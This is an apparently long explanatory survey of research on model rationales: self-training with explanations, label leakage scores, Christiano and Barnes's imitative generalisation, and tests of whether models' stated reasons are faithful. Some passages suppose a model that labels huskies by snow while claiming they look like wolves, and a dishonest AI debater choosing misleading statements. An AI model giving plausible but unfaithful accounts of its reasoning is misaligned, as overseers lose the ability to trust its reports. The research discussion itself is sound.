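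The rationales that helped the classifier were mostly poor explanations. Zhou, Zhang and Tan judged Davinci's rationales for 20 e-SNLI items. Of the rationales written for the correct label, 45% logically supported it, though with only 20 items this figure could easily be 20 points too high or too low. Of those written for a wrong label, 15% supported the correct one, but this figure is less informative because they were meant to defend a different label. However, 95% of the rationales for the correct label contained wording typical of that label, such as "not know" for neutral pairs.

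This suggested that the classifier was relying on the wording. To test the idea, the researchers randomly replaced nouns and verbs in the highest-scoring rationale, turning "The man is smiling, not frowning" into "The sailor is creating, not working". The predicted label changed only 4.5% of the time. Substituting rationales written for the same labels on other items changed it 7.5% of the time. The content of the rationales clearly didn't matter much, but whether their typical wording mattered is less clear, because the classifier also reads the item and could have ignored the altered rationale. The researchers also combined FLamE with a version that uses no explanations, which would make its predictions more stable.

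NILE's accuracy fell sharply in a very similar test. Writing a rationale for each label therefore lets the decision depend on the reasons, but the executor will use them only if it can't learn an easier way to classify during training. Users can run the shuffling test on their own system to check whether its decisions depend on the reasons.

### Bringing in unlabelled items

So far, the executor has learned only from items with known labels. *Self-training* also uses unlabeled items. A model labels them, adds those it labeled most confidently to its training set, and trains again. This can reinforce the model's own mistakes. Rationales might help by carrying information from one item to another or by exposing doubtful labels.

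Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, pursued the first idea with between 70 and 203 human explanations per dataset. A latent variable is a quantity that influences the data but that nobody has recorded. Here it is the explanation e that connects an item x with its label y:

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) p(e | x)

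The sum covers every possible explanation, which is too many to calculate. A generator therefore learns to write explanations in proportion to p(y | x, e) p(e | x), so that those contributing most to the sum appear most often. If two explanations are equally likely for an item, and the executor gives the known label a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.3 with the other, the generator should write the first explanation three times as often as the second. Training alternates between improving the generator with the executor's feedback and improving the executor with the generator's explanations.

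When most items have no label, this training becomes part of a larger loop:

1. The system trains the generator and the executor on the few labelled items, some of which have human explanations.
2. For each unlabelled item, it retrieves the explanations of the ten most similar items that have one. The executor reads the new item alongside these and gives each label a probability.
3. If the highest probability is above a set threshold, the item receives that label provisionally. The generator then writes an explanation for it, and the item joins the labelled set along with its label and explanation.
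4. The system retrains both models on the larger set and returns to step 2. It stops when no unlabelled items remain or the models no longer improve.

The system borrows explanations in step 2 because explanations written without a label were often irrelevant or misleading. A borrowed explanation works like a rule. In one example, a restaurant review is positive because "wonderful" occurs within three words before "food". The paper suggests that this also covers "The food is wonderful, I really enjoyed it", although "wonderful" comes after "food" there. The executor's advantage over code that applies the rule literally is that it can match explanations loosely.

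The gains in F1 were largest when labels were scarce. F1 is high only if a system finds most members of a class and rarely includes anything else. With 107 labelled restaurant reviews, ordinary self-training scored 47.2 and the version with explanations scored 59.5. With 135 laptop reviews, the scores were 42.3 and 63.6. On two datasets about relations between things named in a sentence, the explanations added 5.6 and 6.9 points. When all the labels were available, the method beat its underlying classifier by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

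Human explanations were not enough by themselves, since a method that parses them into labelling functions scored only 38.2 on the restaurant reviews, less than ordinary self-training. In the version trained with all the labels, replacing 80% of the words in the explanations at random reduced the restaurant score from 77.8 to 73.2, below the 75.4 of a classifier without explanations. Unlike the changes in the FLamE experiment, this destroys the typical wording as well as the content, so it doesn't show which one the executor was using. The explanations of similar items may also reveal those items' labels, which the executor could copy. A useful comparison would be to retrieve the labels of similar items without their explanations.

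Zhou, Hu and colleagues warn that the generator can produce an explanation that seems to fit a label even if it doesn't describe how the model made its prediction. Step 3 of their loop doesn't check for this, since it uses only the executor's confidence.

In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) check the rationale instead. They do so because a model's labels were more often correct when people found its rationale plausible. When the task was judging whether a post is offensive, 91.8% of labels with a plausible rationale were correct, compared with 56.4% of the others. For sentence pairs from e-SNLI, the figures were 93.8% and 88.9%, so a plausible rationale was a much weaker sign of a correct label.

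ZARA automates the judgement of plausibility by treating it as an entailment problem. For example, a model asked to find the nonsensical sentence might pick "i drove my computer to the gas station" because "you can't drive a computer". In this task, a good rationale should contradict the chosen sentence. Three existing models, trained to recognise entailment and contradiction, estimate the probability that it does. ZARA adds the label and rationale to the training set if the average estimate is above a threshold, then retrains the original model.

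Each experiment began with 48 labelled examples. Depending on model size, accuracy rose by 4.7 to 6.8 points for finding the nonsensical sentence, 3.6 to 5.4 for recognising offensive posts and 1.2 to 3.0 on e-SNLI. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, the smallest model lost 1.9 points, the middle one hardly changed and the largest gained 4.1. Chen and colleagues suspect that the smaller models forgot some of their general knowledge when they trained on the new items.

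These results compare the retrained model with one trained only on the 48 examples, so they don't separate the benefit of checking rationales from the benefit of having more training items. The e-SNLI results have a further problem, because the checking models were built for that task and may recognise a correct label without using the rationale.

### Label leakage

A rationale can also help an executor simply by giving away the label. Given "This is a complaint because the kettle leaks", an executor can copy the label without using the reason. The typical wording of e-SNLI explanations leaks the label less obviously. Leakage may also explain why the classifier in the FLamE experiments reached 94.5% when it received human explanations of the test items. Zhou, Zhang and Tan take this result as a sign that explanations contain useful new information, but the people who wrote the explanations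 knew the correct labels and may simply have passed them on.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) developed a score that measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the labelling model's answer, right or wrong, while accounting for leakage. Earlier studies had often scored explanations by their resemblance to human ones. That can favour explanations that don't match the model's answer. If a model wrongly answers B, an explanation of the correct answer A will look more human than an explanation of B.

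The observer is usually another language model, trained on the labelling model's outputs. During training, the researchers sometimes hide the item and sometimes the explanation, so that the observer learns to predict from either one alone as well as from both. They then check whether the observer is right about each item when given both the item and the explanation, only the item, and only the explanation. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer is right when given only the explanation.

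The gain for a group of items is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the gains for the two groups:

LAS = ½ (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak the label. On those 80 items, the explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 25 points, or 20 items. On the other 20, they lower it by 5 points, or one item. The raw gain is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 5 = 19 points, while the adjusted gain is (25 − 5) / 2 = 10 points. Most of the raw gain came from the leaking explanations. The adjusted gain weights the two groups equally, so the leaking explanations don't dominate the result just because there are more of them.

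The adjusted score is also more sensitive to chance. If the explanation hadn't misled the observer on that one item, the raw gain would have been 20 and the adjusted gain 12.5. The problem gets worse as leakage becomes more common, and Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak. Among 1,000 such explanations, about 30 would not leak, and one changed prediction among those 30 would shift the score by 1.7 points, compared with 0.05 for one among the other 970.

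Hase and colleagues stress that leaking doesn't make an explanation bad. "The kettle leaks" never mentions the word "complaint", but it would count as leaking because an observer could guess the label from it. The test can't distinguish a good reason from a restated label. A non-leaking explanation can also be uninformative. In one example from a set of commonsense questions, a person explained the answer "economic boom" by repeating another option, "being able to use". An observer who had predicted the answer correctly from the question alone got it wrong after reading this explanation.

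Hase and colleagues found that models that write an explanation for a given label get a higher score than models that write it from the item alone. The best system wrote an explanation for each possible answer and then chose among them, as NILE does, and its score was close to that of human explanations. That isn't a very high standard, since the human explanations include ones like "being able to use". Training a model to help the observer while penalising leakage raised the score in some settings. The score covers only the item that the explanation was written for, so a separate test is needed to find out whether an explanation also helps an observer predict the model's labels for new items.

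## Choosing rules by human judgement as well as by fit

A search that scores rules only by their fit to known labels can't choose between two rules that fit equally well, even when they would label new items differently. People can often tell straight away that one is silly. In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano proposed adding that judgement to the score. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

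Let z be a text that helps people label items. The scheme looks for the text z* with the highest total score:

z* = argmax_z [ log P(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) ]

Here P(z) is the *prior*, or how likely people think z is before seeing any labelled items. The other term uses the probability people give to the correct label yᵢ of item xᵢ when they assume z is true. Without the prior, this would be the score from the ordinary search for a rule, with people as the executor.

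Christiano's example is forecasting. The labelled items are questions from past years whose answers we know, and the unlabelled items are questions about coming years. The text might contain a few ways of extrapolating trends, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. Nobody could study billions of past cases, but a person can read a few pages, judge how plausible they are, and apply them to one case at a time. The text can also express uncertainty, for example as a range for a quantity. In that case, the prior term becomes a penalty for departing from what people believed beforehand.

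The procedure has four steps:

1. People compare candidate texts for plausibility and label some items with their help. Two models learn to imitate these judgements, because the search needs far more of them than people can supply.
2. A program searches for the text with the highest total. Meanwhile, people keep judging the texts that the search has reached, so that the imitating models stay accurate there.
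3. People use z* to label a random sample of the unlabelled items.
4. Another model learns to imitate those labels and labels the rest.

A neural network's behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of items depends on details of its design and training that have little to do with what people would consider reasonable. The last two steps avoid relying on that behaviour. People use z* to handle the change from the labelled set to the unlabelled one, so the final network only labels items from the same set as its training sample.

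Barnes is mainly concerned with models that contain knowledge their supervisors lack. Developers can train a model only on questions whose answers people can supply or check, so the model may learn to give the answers people would give, even when it contains the information needed to give more accurate ones.

### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs labelled by breed, in which every husky is standing on snow. Some huskies in the unlabelled set are on grass. The people who will label that set know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. They could be told that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, or that a photograph with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky.

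Suppose there are ten labelled photographs, four of huskies on snow and six of other dogs on grass, and people using either instruction give the correct label a probability of 0.9 each time. They also think the wolf instruction is 200 times as likely as the snow instruction. With these invented figures and natural logarithms, the scores are:

| | Looks like a wolf | White lower half |
|---|---|---|
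| Prior, P(z) | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| log P(z) | −3.91 | −9.21 |
| Fit to the ten photographs, 10 × log 0.9 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| **Total** | **−4.97** | **−10.26** |
| Probability of "husky" for a husky on grass | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two texts fit equally well, so the difference in their totals comes from their priors. Only the ratio of the priors matters, which is convenient because people find it easier to compare two texts than to put a number on one.

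An auditor should be careful with this score. If the labels came from a model that had learned to look for snow, the snow instruction would describe that model correctly, but the prior would count against it by 200 to 1. Photographs of huskies on grass could correct this. Each one that the model labelled "not a husky" would favour the snow instruction by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, so three of them would outweigh the prior (9³ = 729). But the auditor would have to think of including them. Asking people how likely a model is to have learned each rule would also help, since a model may well pick up a shortcut that nobody would accept as a description of huskies.

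Barnes admits that dog breeds are an unrealistic case, because the labellers could use a guidebook or study the labelled photographs. The scheme is worth using only when no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

### Whether people can judge the text

The scheme depends on people being able to tell which texts are likely, but people are poor at judging even fairly simple claims in advance, which is why they need science. One reply is that scientists also need a prior, because endless theories fit the results of their experiments. People could also use AI assistance to improve their judgement, or adopt the network's own prior if they thought it was better. The quality of the prior is still limited by people's ability to recognise a good one, so it may be little better than a guess on subjects where they have no sense of what is plausible.

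Barnes raised another difficulty in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. One possible z is an instruction to copy the output of a certain large neural network. It fits the labelled items perfectly, but it brings back the original problem, since nobody knows how the network will treat unfamiliar items. People would have to give this z such a low prior that it loses to any text that spells out some of what the network has learned. Barnes thought this might be feasible but was unsure how to represent such a text.

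Long instructions are also harder to judge. The husky instruction is one sentence, but a useful z might contain thousands, and people would have to judge how likely they all are to be true together. Geoffrey Irving, in *Learning the Smooth Prior*, explains why people can't simply estimate a probability for each sentence and multiply the results. Suppose that four sentences describe a husky as wolf-like in slightly different words, a fifth states that tomatoes are usually red, and each has a probability of 0.9. The four paraphrases are nearly always all true or all false, so their joint probability is still about 0.9, and adding the tomato sentence lowers it to about 0.8. Multiplying all five probabilities gives 0.59, which would penalise the text for repetition.

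Scoring the sentences in pairs doesn't solve the problem. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the statements "the first coin shows heads", "the second coin shows heads" and "the coins match" are all true together with probability 1/4, and so are any two of them. If the third statement is instead "the coins differ", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, but all three can't be true at once.

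Irving hopes that the probabilities of small groups of statements will usually be enough, though he could not state this assumption exactly. Rohin Shah, whose discussion with Irving appears in the same document, suggests a debate between two AI systems. If one claims that P(z) is 10⁻³⁰ and the other that it is 10⁻²⁴, they can keep splitting the text in half until they disagree about a single sentence, which a person then judges. Irving objects that this seems to assume people only ever need to consider one or two statements at a time, when the person has to judge the sentence in light of everything else in z, most of which they haven't read. Shah replies that the debaters could quote the relevant parts, as in any debate about a large body of material. But neither Shah nor Irving knows what such a debate would look like or whether a person could check it, and a dishonest debater could choose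 statements that look independent but aren't. Irving's doubts seem justified until someone writes out a workable version.

A more modest reply is that the search needs only a judgement of whether a change makes z more or less likely, not P(z) itself. This saves a lot of work when a change has little bearing on the rest of the text. But in the coin example, changing "match" to "differ" makes the whole text impossible, and a person who had read only part of it would miss that.

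### Whether people can read the text and label well with it

People might choose the right text and still label badly. Barnes points out that dog breeds are probably much harder to teach through written explanations than through examples, because people recognise things partly through unconscious pattern-matching. In *HypoBench*, fine-tuning beat written rules on items from familiar sources, which suggests that language models also lose accuracy when they rely on written rules. Christiano wants the scheme to do at least as well as a directly trained network on familiar items, but he concedes that people reading a few pages wouldn't even match a person who had practised on the labelled items for years.

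Barnes suggests adding diagrams to the text. Christiano proposes letting AI systems help people use a much larger z, perhaps a whole library. Two systems could debate the right label for an item and cite only the relevant passages. This seems more promising than using debate to estimate P(z), because labelling one photograph of a dog requires only a small part of a guidebook. Still, the final network will imitate whatever mistakes people make. It can also make mistakes of its own in cases too rare to appear in its training sample.

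For a hard task, people may be unable to read the text no matter how much help they have. Barnes thinks that a text containing everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long, and it is even less clear how to write instructions about protein folding that a person could understand. Searching through such long texts is also difficult.

Her alternative is to let z be a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as a note that one unit detects dogs' ears. She compares this with giving a blind person instructions for labelling photographs. With text alone, the person would have to calculate where the edges are in each image, pixel by pixel. With a network that has labelled detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats, they could run it and reason from the results.

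The notes could be wrong, however. If someone labelled the snow detector "husky detector", people using the note would do just as well on the original photographs, so they have to use the prior to catch the mistake. A person who saw that snow alone could activate the detector, without ears, a tail or a coat, would find the note implausible. To notice this, people need to understand the network's structure well enough, which is the aim of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

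Christiano originally imagined z as a huge text that another model would produce piece by piece. About a year later, he expected that z would have to resemble the structure of the directly trained network, and he worried that the scheme might only restate the original problem. Irving also thinks z is likely to consist of network weights. If they are right, searching for readable text won't remove the need for interpretability research.

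### A forecaster that explains itself

Training one model to make predictions and explain them would be simpler, but its explanations would not have to match the reasoning behind its predictions, even if it were rewarded for correct predictions and penalised for explanations that sound suspicious. The model could identify huskies by the snow and write that they look like wolves. It could label every training photograph correctly and give sensible-sounding explanations, but it would mislabel the first husky on grass, and people would have had no warning from its earlier explanations.

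In imitative generalisation, people use z to produce the labels. If z left out something they needed, they would mislabel the known photographs and z would get a low score. If z contained the snow instruction, they would label by snow, and anyone reading z could see why. The explanation therefore affects the labels by design, so nobody has to rely on a model's statement that it does.

This connection is incomplete. People may use their own knowledge where z is vague, so the text may not account for every label. The final network learns only to reproduce people's labels, so it may use a different method than they did. And z describes the method people used, so we can't use it to explain how some other model arrived at its labels.

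### A prior fitted to people's judgements

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) tested something close to the first part of the scheme in order to model how people learn concepts. A language model proposes dozens of possible rules in English from some examples. Another model translates each rule into code, which checks the rule against the examples. The system then weights each rule by its prior times its fit and averages the rules' predictions instead of choosing one rule.

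One task was to guess which numbers from 1 to 100 belong to a hidden set, given examples such as 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both include all four. Ellis's model assumes that the examples are random members of the set, apart from a small allowance for noise. There are 50 even numbers in the range and only 7 powers of two (counting 1), so the examples are (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, times as likely under "powers of two". They are another (7/4)⁴, or about 9, times as likely under a rule that lists only those four numbers, so the prior has to rule that one out.

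In Christiano's scheme, people judge directly how plausible a text is. Ellis instead inferred the prior from how people classified items. He represented each rule by numerical features of its wording and adjusted their weights until the system's predictions matched people's answers. In a larger experiment, he used existing data from 1,596 people learning 112 concepts about coloured shapes, such as "the largest in the group". On held-out data, the system accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers, much more than GPT-4 did answering directly. The system's accuracy was within 3% of people's. When Ellis replaced the fitted prior with one based on how probable a language model found the wording, the results were much worse, because that prior depended more on phrasing than on meaning.

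This is good evidence that a system can learn a human-like prior over short rules, and that such a prior helps it classify. It is weak evidence for the rest of the scheme, because code rather than people applied the rules, the items were simple numbers and shapes, and the experiments included no misleading pattern like the snow. Ellis also says it is unclear whether his approach can scale to complex systems of rules.

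There seems to be no published test of the full scheme with language models, although work from 2025 or 2026 may include one. In 2021, Barnes said in the AXRP interview that no version yet seemed likely to work, and she described the scheme in writing as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Researchers could now run a small test by building a labelled set with a pattern like the snow, searching once by fit alone and once by fit and people's judgements of plausibility, and comparing how well people label new items with the two resulting texts. This would show whether the human prior helps with short rules, but not whether people can judge a text too long for them to read.

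## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

In imitative generalisation, people start with a text and use it to label items. An auditor usually starts instead with messages that a model has already labelled and a rule the model gave when asked, and wants to know whether that rule describes how the model chose its labels.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers often conflated. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to question it.

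### Explanations that are good in other ways

Many systems learn to write explanations by imitating human ones, as NILE's generators did. This makes the explanations sound human, but nothing in the training ties them to the model's own reasons. A change that makes explanations more plausible can even make them less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a decision by editing the input to try to change that decision. "Rationale-guided" prompts led to edits that were closer to the evidence people would pick out but less faithful, meaning they were worse at changing the model's decision. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If a model labels a message as a complaint whenever it contains an order number, "it contains an order number" is a faithful explanation that most readers would reject.

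Faithfulness is also different from being right about the world. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, quotes a definition in which Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with giving a correct argument for the task. "It looks like a wolf" is a good reason to call a dog a husky, but it is unfaithful if the model based its answer on the snow in the image. When a model is wrong, a faithful explanation has to include whatever caused the error. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using correct labels to evaluate faithfulness, because doing so favours explanations of what the model should have done.

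To show that a useful explanation can be unfaithful, Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Similarly, a rule can classify items well without describing any model's reasons, as HypoGeniC's rules can with hotel reviews. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that models' explanations of themselves can be highly plausible and highly useful for deciding what to do, even when their faithfulness is questionable.

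Asking readers whether an explanation seems faithful measures only how plausible they find it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell whether it is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

### A matter of degree

A one-sentence rule is far simpler than the computation in a network with billions of weights, so it has to leave something out, and on some inputs it will diverge from the model's reasoning. A researcher who looks for a counterexample will probably find one, whichever method produced the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this kind of refutation unproductive and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice.

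One proposal is to grade faithfulness by task and by input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or faithful for some inputs within a task but not others. For example, the rule "reports a fault with a product" might be a fairly accurate description of how a model classifies messages about kettles but a poor one for messages about deliveries.

Jacovi and Goldberg left other researchers to work out a scale for faithfulness. If faithfulness is about outputs, we can count the items on which an explanation gives the right answer. It's much less clear what it would mean for a description of a computation to be 80% faithful.

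### Outputs or computation

The phrase "reasoning process" can refer to a model's behaviour or to its internal workings. Sherburn and colleagues use the behavioural sense, and call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a sufficiently wide range of new items, including items of a different kind from the examples. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a looser principle, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Researchers can test both using only the model's outputs, which are often all they can see of a commercial model.

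On the internal reading, a faithful explanation describes the computation that produced the label. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, take this view and argue that tests on outputs measure only *self-consistency*, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model may produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes. They also say it is unclear how far the two processes may differ before an explanation stops being faithful, so looking inside the model would not immediately settle whether an explanation is faithful.

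The two readings would be equivalent if two models made the same predictions exactly when they used the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, though they don't defend it. The assumption is false for ordinary programs. One program can multiply 6 by 7 by adding seven sixes, while another looks up the answer in a table. The difference doesn't matter for products in the table, but it does for predicting what each program will do with larger numbers.

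The behavioural reading of faithfulness is enough for a company that wants to forecast how a model will label next month's messages, provided they resemble this month's. An auditor worried about unusual messages needs either a test on a much wider range of messages or some knowledge of how the model computes its labels.

### From agreement to reasons

It is tempting to infer that an explanation is faithful because it classifies well:

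1. With the rule, the executor gives held-out items the same labels as the labelling model.
2. It does so more often than it would without the rule.
3. Therefore, the reasons stated in the rule drive the labelling model's labels.

A researcher can measure whether the two premises are true. But even if they are, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Several rules can fit a model's labels on all the tested items, so agreement on those items doesn't show which rule the model follows. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a model that seems to label strings by the rule "contains the word 'lizard'". It could instead be using "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. The two rules give the same label to every string without "zyrpluk", so researchers can't distinguish them by testing ordinary strings. A researcher who thought of "zyrpluk" could test it, but no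 one could test every possible made-up word.

Sherburn and colleagues consider the longer rule unlikely, given what models learn in training, and rejecting every explanation because of such possibilities would be silly. They aim instead to get the model as close as feasible to the known rule, for example by requiring at least 90% accuracy on types of altered strings that it had not trained on. Fine-tuned GPT-3 made no errors on ordinary test strings for ten kinds of rule. The researchers then trained it on every type of alteration except one and tested it on the one they had left out. It exceeded 90% accuracy on all ten kinds of rule when the omitted alteration was an inserted instruction, on six when it was extra spaces, and on only three when it was a change of text formatting. Perfect accuracy on ordinary strings therefore did not reliably predict accuracy on unfamiliar alterations.

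In practice, the more worrying alternatives are ordinary features that usually occur together, such as huskies and snow, or complaints and order numbers. Suppose the stated rule and the rule the model follows give different labels to 1% of messages. The probability that a random sample of 100 messages contains none of these is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 messages, it falls to about 5%. Even if the sample contains a few, the auditor has to notice them among the other disagreements. The invented example of the hundred messages had 14 disagreements.

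The gain in agreement from having the rule is also hard to interpret. As in the example of the hundred messages, two models that are both usually right often agree even if they make their mistakes independently. If the labelling model is right on 87% of messages, a rule that raised the executor's accuracy from 80% to 89% would therefore raise agreement from about 72% to 79%. This would happen even if the rule came from a customer service textbook and had no connection with the labelling model.

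Shared mistakes are more informative. Among the hundred messages, both models were wrong on the same 5, whereas we would expect only about 1.4 shared mistakes (0.13 × 0.11 × 100) if their mistakes were independent. This suggests that the rule captured something about the labelling model's errors. But some messages are hard, and two unrelated models might both get them wrong.

The executor may also supply knowledge that the explanation lacks. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research in which a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird (2 grams) and a pea (1 gram) to conclude that the hummingbird is heavier. An observer must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. A correct prediction would therefore rely partly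 on the observer's own knowledge of banknotes.

Comparing the executor's score with and without the explanation removes some of this effect, because the executor has the same knowledge both times. However, an explanation can prompt the executor to use knowledge it would otherwise have ignored. For example, "Label the message as an experienced clerk would" gives no reason for any label, but it could raise agreement if both models had learned from similar texts how clerks sort complaints. Mayne and colleagues also test explanations written by other models, because any plausible explanation might help an observer by adding context or drawing its attention back to the model's original answer.

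Finally, the labelling model may have worked out its rule from the labelled examples, as an outsider would. In the experiments by Sherburn and colleagues, the prompt that asks for the rule also contains the labelled strings. GPT-4 stated the correct rule 72% of the time for the three kinds of rule it classified best, but when the researchers tried the task by hand, 16 examples were enough to work out even the most complex rule. GPT-4 might have reported how it classified the strings, or it might have read the examples and written the most likely continuation. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two, and they describe a correct answer as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be explaining its internal process.

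A rule inferred from a model's labels could still be true of the model. An outsider who notices that every message with an order number gets the label "complaint" may have found the real cause. But if the labelling model also found its rule by looking at the labels, there is no reason to trust its explanation over the outsider's. To find out whether models have any privileged access to their own decisions, researchers have to compare them with outside observers. Whether a stated reason affects the label is a separate question, which researchers can answer only by changing the input or something inside the network.

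### Whose labels the rule explains

Suppose a company gives an executor the rule "reports a fault with a product", and the executor labels a message about a leaking kettle as a complaint. If the company replaces the rule with "reports a late delivery" and the label changes, that is good evidence that the rule governs the executor's labels. It isn't evidence about the labelling model, which labelled the message before the rule existed and would give it the same label whatever the rule was.

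An explanation can influence a model's answer without describing how the model reached its original answer. This is easy to miss when the same model writes the explanation and then uses it. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) defines faithfulness as consistency with a model's answer-generating behaviour. In one of its measures, a model answers a question and explains its answer, and the explanation is then edited to argue for a different answer. The model answers the question again with the edited explanation in its prompt. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

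If a model changes its answer when its explanation is edited, this shows that it follows an explanation it is given. But if the model wrote the original explanation only after answering, that explanation could not have guided its first answer. A model that chose its first answer because of an irrelevant word, made up a plausible reason and then followed the edited version would still pass the test. The model acts first as a labelling model and then as an executor, and the test measures its behaviour as an executor.

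Unlike the auditor, the company can act on this distinction by replacing the labelling model's labels with the executor's. It can then tell a customer that the decision was based on the written rule, at least to the extent that the executor followed it. The company needs to check this, because the executor may fill gaps in the rule or ignore it, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that a system is interpretable just because of its design. One way to check is to swap the rule, as with the kettle. An auditor investigating past decisions can't change the system that made them, so having an executor that follows the rule doesn't help.

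### Whether a model could report its own mechanism

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model cannot report how it produced its own output. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more text. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, the weights or the *activations* (the numbers the network computed while producing the first output). If the model can't access this information when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect it. Sarkar thinks that asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt makes no difference, because the explanation still isn't based on the mechanism.

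He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they explain. He thinks they can still be useful. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does, and an exoplanation can help with that or prompt the user to consider whether the answer is right. But he wants systems to include a disclaimer when users ask for an explanation.

The argument depends on whether the information is inaccessible, which doesn't follow just from running the model again. Within a conversation, today's language models compute each new word partly from their internal results for earlier words, including results that contributed to the label. Some information about how the model chose the label may therefore be available when it writes the explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model uses that information and can put it into words.

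Another reply is that Sarkar asks for too much. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that critics who say models can't explain themselves equate explaining with reporting the chain of activations behind an output. Sarkar notes that people rarely mention neurons when they explain their behaviour, and that their explanations usually serve their purpose. This part of the dispute is largely about the word "explanation". An auditor doesn't need a list of activations, but does need to know whether the stated reason affected the output. An explanation such as "because it contains an order number" can be true or false of what the network responds to, even though it doesn't mention weights.

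There is some evidence that models can learn to describe their own internals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to describe the original's *features*, which are patterns of activity in a network that respond to particular kinds of input. For example, a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might have the description "city names". On features it had not seen in training, the fine-tuned model's descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to existing ones. The model scored 40 without fine-tuning, and reusing the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, so the fine-tuned model had learned to do more than reuse descriptions from its training.

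This shows that a language model can sometimes describe such a mechanism, but it only partly answers Sarkar. The researchers fed each feature into the model in its input, which gave the model the access that Sarkar thinks is missing in ordinary use. They also trained the copy that wrote the explanations and left the original unchanged, which they admit is not self-explanation in the strictest sense.

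Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looked for such access in ordinary explanations. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. That sentence raised the rate of choosing the option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models in the study attributed them to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The transcripts can't show whether the expert's opinion had no effect on the explanation or influenced it without being mentioned.

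Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for a pattern in the activations that recorded which option the expert had named, changed the activations along that pattern, and measured the effect on the model's next word as it began its explanation. In the strongest case, this had a clearly larger effect than changing a comparable random pattern, which many researchers would have accepted as evidence that the explanation used the expert's opinion. But a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled records of the expert's choice produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it didn't depend on which option the expert had named. One further model passed the test on a single measure, but the changes being compared differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret.

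Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments don't show whether the explanations draw on the cause of the answer. The failed tests don't support Sarkar's stronger claim either, since the information could have reached the explanation by a route the experiments didn't cover.

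## Testing stated reasons by changing the input

Suppose a model labels a message as a complaint and gives the customer's leaking kettle as the reason. An auditor who suspects that the order number was the real reason can delete the number and run the model again. If the label changes, the number affected the label, and the explanation left it out. Most tests of stated reasons follow this pattern and need only the model's outputs.

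### Inserting words that change the label

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for such changes. The researchers trained small models to label items and explain the labels, and a separate editor model to insert words that would change the label. For each item, the editor tried four candidate insertions at each of four random positions. When an insertion changed the label but the explanation of the new label contained none of the inserted words, the researchers counted the explanation as unfaithful.

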